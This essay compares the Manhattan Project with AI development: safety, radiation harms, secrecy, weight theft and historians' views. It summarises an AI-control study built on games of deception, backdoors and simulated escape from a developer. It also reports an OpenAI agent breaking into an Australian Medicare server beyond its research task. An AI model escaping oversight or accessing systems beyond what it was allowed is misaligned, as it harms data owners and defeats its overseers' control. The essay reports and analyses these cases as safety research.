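To measure how well this works, they had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard". In one game, villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. In another, a judge must decide which of two opposed debaters is right without seeing the text they are arguing about. A third asks the Guard to spot a backdoor that the Houdini has hidden in a computer program, and the fourth simulates an AI trying to escape from the company that built it. The researchers rated the players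 with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard an even chance, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

They then asked how Guard and Houdini ratings in each game rise with a model's general ability. With these curves they could estimate how likely a chain of supervision is to succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each of three steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 73 per cent of the time.

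For a final system 400 points stronger in general ability than the first supervisor, the best chain succeeded an estimated 51.7 per cent of the time in the debate game, 13.5 per cent in the hidden-killer game, 10.0 per cent with backdoors and 9.4 per cent in the escape simulation. A judge who guesses at random in the debate game is right half the time, which makes that result less encouraging. If each failure is counted as a loss of control, the probability of losing control ranges from 48 to 91 per cent.

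These figures are not estimates for any real system, and the researchers do not claim they are. The models deceived because a prompt told them to, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and a simulated escape is much easier than a real one. Engels and colleagues think the same method could estimate the Compton constant if researchers applied it to realistic training and monitoring. They also note that a developer would face the risk repeatedly. If each new round of oversight has a 10 per cent chance of failing permanently, the chance of still being in control drops below half after seven rounds, compared with about 231,000 rounds if the chance of failure is three in a million.

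The main objection is that nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the physics behind LA-602. Bethe knew the forces between nuclei and could put an upper limit on the energy fusion would supply. No known law limits how well a future model could deceive its supervisors, and success against today's models in a game is weak evidence about what that model will do. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that the possibility of controlling AGI "has not been formally established", and that people cannot fully control advanced AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes a new institute through which mathematicians hope to give the subject a better theoretical foundation.

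Experts disagree widely about the chance of losing control of AI, which shows how little the present evidence settles. According to Engels and colleagues, Yann LeCun has put it close to zero, Dario Amodei at 10 to 20 per cent, and Geoffrey Hinton high enough to make loss of control the default outcome. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier company using such oversight protocols in production, so a failure rate for them might describe a safeguard that is not in use.

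Asking for the number still has some value. American regulators expect a reactor design to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year, and a designer who has to meet a figure must write down assumptions that others can challenge. If a company could not justify an estimate of its own below, say, 10 per cent, the public would learn something important. The danger is false precision. Compton's figure has lasted for decades with no calculation behind it, and a company in a race would be tempted to choose the games in which its safeguards do well. Kent's outside experts would help with that.

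It would be more useful to borrow the 1946 method of assuming the worst at each uncertain step and checking whether the system is still safe. For AI, this would mean assuming that a powerful model will try to escape and showing that the safeguards would hold. Researchers have drafted a structure for such an argument, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that nobody has yet demonstrated one. Trinity is a poor precedent for going ahead with AI under uncertainty because its physicists had an argument that AI developers lack.

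### Radiation and the people it reached

The project had rules about radiation from the start. Dose limits had existed for nearly a decade before Oak Ridge opened, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology*, partly because people who painted watch dials with radium had fallen ill and died. A section of Compton's Chicago laboratory built devices to monitor workers' exposure. At Los Alamos, a young doctor named Louis Hempelmann ran health and safety and took regular blood samples, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project*.

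The Manhattan Project had a good record on ordinary accidents. It employed about 600,000 people in total. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, its managers claimed that injury rates at Oak Ridge and Hanford were 62 per cent below those of private industry. Los Alamos had 24 fatal accidents between 1943 and 1946. Most were in construction, and only four involved scientists.

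But the 62 per cent is the project's own figure, and an injury rate does not include cancers that appear twenty years later or harm outside the project's sites. Large amounts of radioactive material reached the Columbia River at Hanford and the Clinch River in Tennessee, and many of the records became known only decades later. Safety was not always the first use of the new instruments. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Radiation and Safety Monitoring*, the physicist James Schoke recalls that his first uranium detectors were meant to catch thieves.

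Some of the most dangerous work at Los Alamos was finding out how much uranium or plutonium would sustain a chain reaction. Physicists brought pieces together by hand until the assembly was nearly critical, and called this "tickling the dragon's tail". The historian Barton Hacker's study of the project's radiation safety is titled *The dragon's tail* (1987). Hacker knew the official records well, and he was not wholly an outsider. From 1979 he worked as historian to a radiation-dose project of the Department of Energy, which inherited the weapons laboratories, according to Oregon State University's *Barton C. Hacker Papers, 1955-1995*.

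In June 1945 water leaked into a uranium assembly at Los Alamos and set off a chain reaction, but nobody died. The fatal accidents came after the race had ended. On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working at night with only a guard present, stacking heavy bricks around a plutonium core to reflect neutrons back into it. He dropped a brick onto the assembly, received a massive dose of radiation and died 25 days later, aged 24.

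On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core. He was holding two halves of a beryllium shell apart with a screwdriver, which slipped. He died nine days later. Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand only after this accident, when it moved to remote-controlled machines.

No deadline required either man to take that risk. They may have learned to work this way during the war and kept the habit after the reason for it was gone. Weaker safety accepted as a temporary measure could persist in the same way. The claim that races cause accidents is also too simple, because part of the cause here was confidence among experts who had done something dangerous many times without being hurt.

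The plutonium injections have a similar chronology. To estimate from a worker's urine how much plutonium he had absorbed, doctors needed to know how fast the body gets rid of it. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working with the project and its successor injected plutonium into eighteen hospital patients. The first was Ebb Cade, a construction worker hospitalized at Oak Ridge after a car crash. The presidential committee that investigated the experiments in the 1990s concluded that, with one exception, the patients had probably not been told they were subjects of an experiment from which they could expect no medical benefit.

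The injections were meant to make workers safer, as thousands of them were about to handle a new and poisonous metal. This explains why the doctors wanted the information quickly, but it doesn't excuse deceiving the patients. Fifteen of the eighteen injections took place after Japan surrendered, so they can't be attributed to the war. Secrecy let the practice continue without outside challenge.

At Trinity, the deadline directly affected safety. President Truman was to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, Germany, on 17 July 1945, and Groves wanted a result by then. The project's meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, had preferred other dates because thunderstorms were likely on 16 July, the planned test date, and rain could bring radioactive dust down on nearby settlements. Groves and Oppenheimer kept the date but waited an hour and a half for the storms to pass. The Army did not warn residents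 beforehand. It had trucks ready to evacuate them and sent monitors to track the cloud, but it evacuated nobody.

Five days later Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, advised Groves to hold any similar test at a site with nobody living within 150 miles. The next American tests took place in the Pacific, where fallout harmed other people.

Fallout from Trinity reached 46 states within ten days, according to *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (2023), which models 94 tests in New Mexico and Nevada. The highest concentration it finds at the Trinity site is about a sixth of the highest in Nevada. The number of states reached doesn't measure how many people were harmed, because a sensitive model can trace amounts far too small to matter. In 2020 the National Cancer Institute published dose estimates for people who had lived in New Mexico. It found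 significant exposures only in small areas just northeast of the site, though its estimates depend on what people could remember 75 years later about their food, milk and water.

### When caution protected the schedule

The chemical company DuPont built the Hanford reactors. Physicists in Chicago had designed them with about 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel, but DuPont's engineers were used to processes behaving differently at full scale and insisted on room for 2,004. Some of the physicists thought this was a waste of time and money.

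The first Hanford reactor started up in late September 1944. Within about a day its power fell to zero, and some hours later it began to recover on its own. John Wheeler and Enrico Fermi worked out that fission was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbed enough neutrons to stop the chain reaction and then decayed with a half-life of about nine hours. The reactor needed more uranium to overcome the effect, and DuPont had already built extra tubes that could hold it. With only 1,500 tubes, the company would have had to redesign the reactors, losing months that the project could hardly spare. Hanford produced the plutonium for the Trinity test and the Nagasaki bomb.

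DuPont's spare capacity was meant to guard against the unknown more than to protect workers, but it supports the idea that caution can sometimes be exercised without slowing a project overall. It is limited evidence, because people are more likely to remember a precaution that saved the schedule than one that delayed it by a month and turned out to be unnecessary.

Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, described the second case in a talk some thirty years later. A colleague visiting Oak Ridge had noticed workers moving containers of uranium solution with no idea that it could be dangerous. Their officers knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and kept less than that in any one place. But the officers did not know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. A far smaller quantity can therefore go critical in solution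 than as dry metal.

Los Alamos sent Feynman to inspect the plant. He concluded that rules about how far apart to store the drums would not be enough, because people who didn't understand the reason for them would sooner or later break them. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if the Army objected, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the workers knew what they were handling. The officer in charge thought about it for a few minutes and agreed. Once the workers understood the danger, they began to devise their own precautions.

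Feynman said that the plant would otherwise have blown up. Such an accident would more likely have produced a burst of radiation than an explosion, but the burst could have killed people nearby and stopped production of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Compartmentalisation, the rule that people should learn only what their own task required, had made an accident harder to prevent.

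## Secrecy in the Manhattan Project and in AI companies

The Manhattan Project hid the bomb from Congress, the press and nearly all of its own workers, but Soviet agents inside the project still passed the design to Moscow. AI companies tell the public far more about their work, but they also run models that nobody outside the companies can examine. A thief who copied one of these models would gain more than the Soviet agents did.

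### The physicists' own ban on publication

Scientists tried to keep fission research secret before any government asked them to. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and by 1935 he was proposing that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how little support he found. When Szilard raised the idea with Enrico Fermi in New York in early 1939, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and thought it cautious to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it cautious to assume that it would work.

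Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was studying the same question, and told him to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March 1939 the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction requires.

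Szilard and his friends then persuaded leading American and British physicists to hold back further papers, but Joliot refused to join them. He believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, and feared losing credit and funding to those who broke it. Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (August 1945), traces the refusal to a single letter that reached an American journal before all the Americans had joined. Part of Joliot's reasoning fits a trust dilemma, since he saw no point in holding back unless others did too. Publication continued for about another year.

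A second attempt to withhold findings succeeded. In April 1940, with Europe at war, the physicist Gregory Breit proposed that American journal editors send papers they were unsure about publishing to a committee. Taking part was voluntary, and Smyth congratulated the country's scientists on their complete cooperation. That spring, physicists in America and Britain left some of the most important findings unpublished, including that a reactor could make plutonium and that enough uranium-235 could be separated for a bomb. The discoverers of plutonium held back their paper until 1946, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

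The sudden scarcity of British and American papers on fission was itself a clue to the secret work. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed it and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy.

### Keeping staff, press and Congress in the dark

Once the Army took over in 1942, secrecy was compulsory. General Groves relied mainly on compartmentalisation, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In *Loose Talk*, Shapin (2021) reports Alex Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 per cent of employees knew before Hiroshima that they were building an atomic weapon.

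At Los Alamos the colour of a badge showed what its wearer could know. Guards with yellow badges could enter the technical areas, but nobody was allowed to tell them anything classified. Clerks wore blue. Technicians and secretaries wore red and could know a great deal about their own task but nothing beyond it. Scientists with white badges could attend a weekly colloquium on problems from across the laboratory. Oppenheimer had insisted on these meetings, telling Groves that technical progress depended on scientists talking freely across their specialisms. Full compartmentalisation would therefore have slowed the work, and Feynman found at Oak Ridge that compartmentalisation also made it more dangerous.

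Groves wanted newspapers to print nothing that disclosed vital information or even drew attention to the project, according to his memoir, as quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information* (2025). Investigators followed up even the most innocent leaks. When several clergymen in the South preached in 1943 about the energy in uranium-235, they traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The project's official history recorded over 1,500 leaks, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014).

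If the Germans had found out about the Manhattan Project, they probably couldn't have stopped it, but Congress could have cut off the money or forced a public debate. Project leaders feared that Congress would do so, as Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data*. In December 1942, Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that the full programme would cost $400 million, which he called a "serious figure". He thought that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", so he wanted money that the president could spend at his own discretion. Roosevelt approved $500 million later that month, according to OSTI. The final cost was about $2 billion, five times Bush's estimate.

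By 1944 officials could no longer find enough money for the Manhattan Project in other budgets and had to ask Congress. The New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson describes how they kept the request secret in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Congress approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production", and only seven or eight of its members knew what the money was for. One senator was invited to the briefing by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. When the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, saw one of the informed congressmen talking to a reporter, he took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter never did.

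When Henry Stimson told members of this small group in February 1944 that there was probably a race, they had no way to learn that the British already thought otherwise. Secrecy kept the people paying for the project from challenging the claim.

Other members of Congress asked questions and got no answers. Stimson persuaded Senator Harry Truman to call off an inquiry, and nobody told Truman about the bomb until he became president in April 1945. In February 1945, Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to attack the project's budget and make public the rumours he had heard, including one that a barrel of the new material would keep Berlin burning for a year. Stimson still refused to explain, and Engel backed down.

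Secrecy alone cannot fairly be blamed for the fivefold increase in cost. Bush made his estimate before anyone had built the plants, and open projects with no precedent also overrun. But an open project would have had to justify each increase to Congress, and somebody might then have asked whether Germany was still a reason to continue.

A small group decided what the bomb was for. In October 1941 Roosevelt limited discussion of bomb policy to himself, the vice-president, Stimson, the Army's chief of staff, Bush and James Conant. The group stayed below a dozen people throughout the war, according to Wellerstein (2013) in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. He thinks secrecy hid the shift from deterring a German bomb to using an American one, and left the long-term consequences barely examined.

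### What Soviet agents took

Soviet intelligence heard about British and American plans for a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the Manhattan Project began. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, later gave the Soviets detailed information on the weapon's design. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, approached the Soviets in November 1944, and his information helped confirm Fuchs's reports. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also passed on information. None of the three knew about the other two. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts a fourth spy, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, whose role became publicly known only in 2019.

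The first Soviet bomb was almost identical in design to the Trinity device. OSTI estimates that espionage brought it forward by at least 12 to 18 months. Without the spies, the American monopoly might have lasted five years or more instead of four. Stalin already knew more about the American bomb than most members of Congress did, which is probably why he seemed unimpressed when Truman told him at Potsdam about a terrible new weapon.

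Secrecy may have worked better against Germany. OSTI credits the project's security officers with keeping the bomb secret from Germany and Japan. Wellerstein gives more weight to how weak German and Japanese spying in America was, noting that their spies missed several prominent leaks. Germany's ignorance was still valuable, because clear proof of the American effort might have led German leaders to reconsider whether to build a bomb.

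Soviet agents could steal drawings, but a country that had them still needed uranium, reactors and years of construction to build a bomb. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in November 1945 that the secrets worth keeping were the production methods, which the Americans had developed "at enormous expense and on a gigantic scale".

### What AI companies keep to themselves

A thief who steals an AI model needs much less than the Soviet Union did, which still had to build a bomb from the information Fuchs passed on. A model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds, fit in a file measured in terabytes. Anyone who copies the file has the finished product and needs only enough compute to run it.

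AI companies treat model weights as trade secrets. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes a scale of protection developed by researchers at RAND, from SL1, which stops amateur hackers, to SL5, which should stop the most capable state agencies. Such an agency might have more than 1,000 people working for years. While some hacked the network, others could recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery or study a data centre's power use for clues about the model inside. Sella Nevo, the RAND work's lead author, thinks a project needs SL5 only if it matters enough for a leading state to make stealing from it a top priority. If frontier AI is as valuable as the race argument assumes, it meets that condition.

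Selling access to a model creates another way for its abilities to leak. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, which gives the smaller model some of the same abilities without the developer obtaining the larger model's weights. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation to make its R1 model. Nevo said in 2025 that nobody knew how to put a model on the internet and be sure that users could not extract sensitive information from it, including its weights.

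Companies also withhold many of their training methods, as the physicists did with fission research after 1940, though the companies' reasons are mostly commercial. The methods are harder to guard than a file because researchers remember them when they change employers. Rivals could also learn something from the subjects on which a company's scientists have stopped publishing, as Flerov did with the physicists.

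An AI company's unreleased models are the closest counterpart to wartime Los Alamos. Outsiders may learn that such a model exists only when something goes wrong. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that an "internal prototype" had taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Some companies publish reports on the risks of their models but remove passages first. They can have good reasons, since a full account of how a safeguard fails would help people get around it. But readers cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company.

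### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, read parts of internal files and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the company also said that this was an internal model without the safeguards of its public products.

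OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. For up to eight weeks the company apparently did not know what its agent had done, and for at least four more weeks it knew but did not tell the agency. OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating first, and accepts that it should have shared early findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the wait "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

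The government was slow as well. OpenAI had emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where no one read the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days.

Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI stayed silent because of China or a competitor. The first eight weeks look like a failure of monitoring, which is a separate worry, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The later delay is harder to defend, because a private warning to the agency in August would have revealed nothing about weights or training methods, so the silence did not protect any lead.

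The aftermath had no equivalent during the war, when Representative Engel could not get an answer to a letter. OpenAI apologised publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). In November a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the affair.

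### A product on public sale

AI companies differ most from the Manhattan Project in that they have customers. The public first learned of the atomic bomb when the United States used one. AI companies sell their models to anyone who will pay, so users, academics and competitors find faults that the developers missed. The leading companies also publish safety reports when they release major models.

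The wartime government published its own report only after it had used the bomb. Smyth's history came out within days of the bombing of Nagasaki and sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. It explained chain reactions and plutonium production but left out implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core. Officials intended it partly to set the limits of what people could safely discuss. A company's safety report has a similar weakness, since the developer chooses what goes in, but it appears while customers and governments can still act on it.

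### How outsiders could review a secret model

Weak security undermines the reason for racing. Suppose a developer skips two months of tests to finish a model two months sooner, and a rival steals the weights the day training ends. The rival also gets the model two months sooner, so the developer has gained no lead, and two countries are now running a model that hasn't had those tests. Premise 4 of the race argument, that cutting safety raises the chance of winning, therefore depends on the developer being able to stop rivals from stealing its model. A government that believed in the race would pay for better security before it gave up any tests.

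Strong secrecy has the opposite fault of shutting out people who might find a danger. The Manhattan Project's physicists had only each other to check their work on atmospheric ignition. But the American bomb effort had one precedent for outside review. In spring 1941 the head of the government's uranium committee wanted an impartial assessment, and the National Academy of Sciences appointed a group under Arthur Compton. The group produced three reports by November. It had not seen the British scientists' findings, so the government had two independent opinions. It assessed whether a bomb was feasible and worth the money, not whether it was safe, and Compton later ran part of the project. Still, the group did its review without publishing anything.

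Reviewing an AI model in secret should be easier, because evaluators do not need a copy of the weights. They can send questions to a model that stays on the company's own servers. Customers already do this with models on sale, so a few evaluators add little risk there. Giving evaluators access to an unreleased model adds some risk, which the company can limit by recording every question and capping the number.

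Evaluators could not have discovered the Medicare breach just by asking questions, because the model was not on sale and the evidence was in OpenAI's records. They would need access to internal models, including versions without the usual safeguards, and to logs of what agents have done. They could also read the full risk report on company premises and state publicly whether the passages removed from the published version change its conclusions. Companies could allow all of this without showing evaluators the weights, though logs and unredacted reports can contain hints about methods.

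Training methods are the hardest case. A model may behave well in tests because its developer trained it on similar ones, and an evaluator who knows nothing about the training may not be able to tell. A company could let a few vetted people interview its researchers and read descriptions of the training without taking copies. This is roughly the kind of access a white badge gave at Los Alamos, and proposals to place evaluators inside companies rely on the same idea. A reviewer could still remember too much and talk to a rival. Fuchs is a reason to take that risk seriously, but he was one of the scientists building the weapon, and every AI company already trusts its own staff with more than a reviewer would see.

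### The debate over a closed national project

A national AGI project modelled on the Manhattan Project could go further and take the most capable systems out of public reach. The best argument for doing so is security. A government can offer counter-intelligence and vetting that companies lack, and if outsiders can't query a model, it is much harder for them to train a copy on its outputs. A single project would also remove the pressure that American companies put on each other to release first.

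AI Frontiers describes strict security that might keep a model's weights in guarded buildings with thick walls, on computers cut off from outside networks and checked for hidden flaws. Staff would leave their phones at the door and undergo background checks that can take months or years. By one count, nearly half of the top AI researchers originally came from China, and many of them might not pass. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicted that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Nevo thinks this overstates the burden, because most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the full weights, and only small groups would have to accept the strictest rules.

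In 1942, the Navy refused Compton a clearance because he had signed some political petitions. Bush overruled the Navy, reasoning that a scientist under suspicion who had sworn secrecy and was being watched could spread less information than one left outside the project.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, oppose a closed project on broader grounds. They argue that a secret military programme would concentrate power in a few hands and make the public suspicious of AI. It might also set off a contest to build power stations and data centres, at which China excels. They reject the idea of AGI as a single "wonder weapon", because it would be useful in countless fields and a country would gain most by spreading it through its economy. They also think it is too late to keep the knowledge secret, since the basic techniques have been spreading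 around the world since 2017. They prefer the model of the Apollo programme, which was public and run by civilians. They want a similar programme for AI to fund safety research, protect expensive models from theft and pursue diplomacy with China.

The point about knowledge is only partly convincing. General techniques have spread, but a closed project would guard the weights of a particular model, which have not. Openness does not prevent haste either. Apollo was also a race, and its publicity did not prevent the fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967. The objection about power is stronger. The Manhattan Project shows that very few people may decide what a secret technology is for. A closed AGI project would also lose the customers and independent researchers who now find faults in released models.

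Secrecy would also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, saw the work at Los Alamos and argued in a memorandum of July 1944 that only openness between countries could deal with the danger of atomic weapons. He met Roosevelt and Churchill but persuaded neither. Stalin might have built a bomb whatever they offered him. But if the contest over AI is a trust dilemma, a hidden project gives the other side good reason to suspect that its rival is not holding back.

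## How historians compare the two

Some historians reject the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project, while others accept it and use it to argue for restraint. None of the historians discussed here treats it as a reason to weaken safety.

### What calls for a new Manhattan Project leave out

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, examined the phrase "new Manhattan Project" in 2013, before the present AI race. He found that somebody was calling for one almost every week, for cancer, solar power or even nutritional supplements. The phrase had been rare during the Cold War and became common only after the Soviet Union fell. He argued that people who use it forget how secret the original project was, how far it went over budget and how little oversight it had.

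The Manhattan Project spent about 80 per cent of its money on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and 4 per cent on the laboratory at Los Alamos, although people tend to picture it as a triumph of science. On that evidence, a crash programme could do more for AI's data centres and power supply than for the unsolved problem of controlling a superintelligence.

According to Wellerstein, the United States came out of the war with no coherent policy on atomic energy at home or abroad. Officials assumed there was a single atomic "secret" to protect and that the American monopoly would last.

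Wellerstein allowed an exception for a threat as grave as the feared Nazi bomb, which might warrant another Manhattan Project, though nobody should expect it to be orderly or democratic. People who make the race argument could reply that a Chinese superintelligence is such a threat, so the exception does not settle the main dispute. A state that relied on it would still have to find out what its rival was building.

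### Five differences and one likeness

Joseph Martin, a historian of science, and Marta Halina, a philosopher of science, made a more detailed comparison in 2019. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, list these differences:

1. Physicists had done the hard science before the project began. It drew on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence.
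2. The project had a narrow technical problem and a clear test of success. After Trinity, everyone involved knew that the bomb worked. Researchers don't agree on how they would recognise AGI.
3. Refugees from Europe and wartime mobilisation brought an unusual share of the world's experts together to work on one goal. AI researchers work for competing companies with different aims.
4. The $2 billion budget, about $30 billion in 2019 money, was on a scale that a state will probably provide only in wartime.
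5. Fear of a Nazi bomb drove the work. Martin and Halina thought that no worry about AI came close to it.

The fourth difference has disappeared. Klare (2025) writes in *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment* that five American companies expected to spend $320 billion on data centres and other construction in 2025 alone. That is more than ten times Martin and Halina's adjusted figure for the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, and no wartime state is providing the money.

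The fifth has weakened too, but today's fear is partly a fear of the technology itself. Garton Ash (2026) reports in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, puts the chance of human extinction at 50 per cent because he has no idea how to estimate the real number. A physicist who feared a German bomb in 1942 had a reason to work faster, whereas fear of losing control of AI is a reason to slow down.

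Companies have built very capable models without a theory of intelligence, so the first difference has held them back less than Martin and Halina expected. It still matters for safety, because AI developers have no theory comparable to the physics that Manhattan Project scientists used to rule out igniting the atmosphere.

The one similarity is that building either technology is different from managing it well. In the Franck Report of 1945, scientists in Chicago predicted an arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb in war, but officials used it anyway. Martin and Halina expect people in power to also use AI in whatever ways suit them.

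Other writers draw different lessons about the scientists. In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Posner (2026) likens the alarm of AI researchers to that of the bomb makers, who felt powerless to impose limits. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) relates today's AI warnings to a book on the Cold War by the historian of science Benjamin Wilson. Wilson gives a less flattering account of experts in universities and think tanks, who he says gained money and power by advising the government on the weapons they warned about.

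Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid. Private companies built the grid piece by piece, amid disputes about who should control it, and it could work on a large scale only once governments regulated it. Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a business scholar, argued in Foreign Policy that AI should be compared with nuclear weapons rather than electrification, because AI and nuclear weapons both had early years of brinkmanship, speculation and weak institutions.

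Each comparison suits a different problem. The power grid is the better guide to a technology that spreads through the whole economy, which is why AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects nuclear models of regulation. But engineers can restart a failed grid, so its history offers little guidance on irreversible accidents.

### Private money and private decisions

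In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) thinks the Manhattan comparison is popular partly because it consoles people. He argues that people facing an uncertain future turn to a story whose ending they know. They remember that the West won, and they talk more about the project than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. As a result, they underestimate how new their own situation may be. This may explain the comparison's appeal, but the comparison could still be accurate.

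Tooze's stronger argument is about who pays for a technology and who profits from it. He made it in an October 2026 essay for the Financial Times, which Caixin published in Chinese. The Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of search engines and advertising at private companies. These companies first paid for it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as costs rose. In Tooze's words, "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" now drive the dangerous technologies.

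Private companies also took part in the nuclear programme. DuPont built the Hanford reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Tooze himself cites an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, and says that contractors worked to keep Washington alarmed so that the money would keep coming. Unlike companies in the wartime project, AI companies now decide what to build and risk their own and their lenders' money.

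This makes AI more expensive to stop. Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. The remark helps explain why nobody halts the AI boom, but it is not an argument against longer tests, which would cost far less than ending the boom. A project without shareholders can also be hard to stop. The Diff, drawing on an engineering history by Brian Potter, reports that one motive for finishing the bomb, late in the project, was that people did not want to have spent unprecedented sums on something that contributed nothing to the war.

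Tooze also points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation. Weapons that threatened all of humanity came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. The wartime scientists had ruled out the possibility that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, so they left no example of how to proceed with a project whose builders believe it might end in human extinction.

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons finds one part of the nuclear comparison helpful because it draws attention to concentrated power. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. The heads of frontier AI companies likewise decide whether to release models that could harm millions of people, although the harm would come later, when others misuse the models. Some members of Congress want to require more than one person to decide on the first use of nuclear weapons, as some other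 nuclear states already do. Gibbons also thinks writers have paid too little attention to how nuclear safety compares with AI safety and to the Manhattan framing itself.

The president's sole authority took shape after the bombings, when President Truman insisted on strong presidential control. According to Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, Wellerstein argues in his latest book that Truman did not understand that Hiroshima was a city until after it was destroyed, and that he had no warning of the second bomb. Other historians assume he knew more. If Wellerstein is right, the wartime danger was almost the reverse of the one Gibbons describes, because the man formally in charge did not know what his own government was about to do.

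Gibbons also quotes a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay on problems with the nuclear analogy. The essay argues that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. This is one of the clearest differences between the cases, and it affects the consequences of weaker safety, since a fault in a released model can reach a very large number of users at once.

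Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security studies, uses the comparison as a warning. Klare says an "Oppenheimer moment" comes when senior officials unleash a potentially cataclysmic technology without knowing the consequences or first adopting rigorous safeguards. He thinks President Trump reached one in July 2025 with his AI Action Plan. Six months earlier, Trump had revoked an order that, in Klare's account, made companies test advanced models for dangerous failures. Trump acknowledged "peril as well as progress" but cited the peril as another reason to be first.

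Klare overstates Oppenheimer's power, since the president and a few advisers decided how the government would use the bomb. The dangers also differ, because the bombs killed people by working as intended, whereas Klare worries mainly that AI will fail. But he also expects America's rivals to match its progress fairly quickly and probably for less money. If he is right, skipping tests would give America only a short lead, which counts directly against the argument that a race justifies weaker safety.

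### Scholars who accept the comparison

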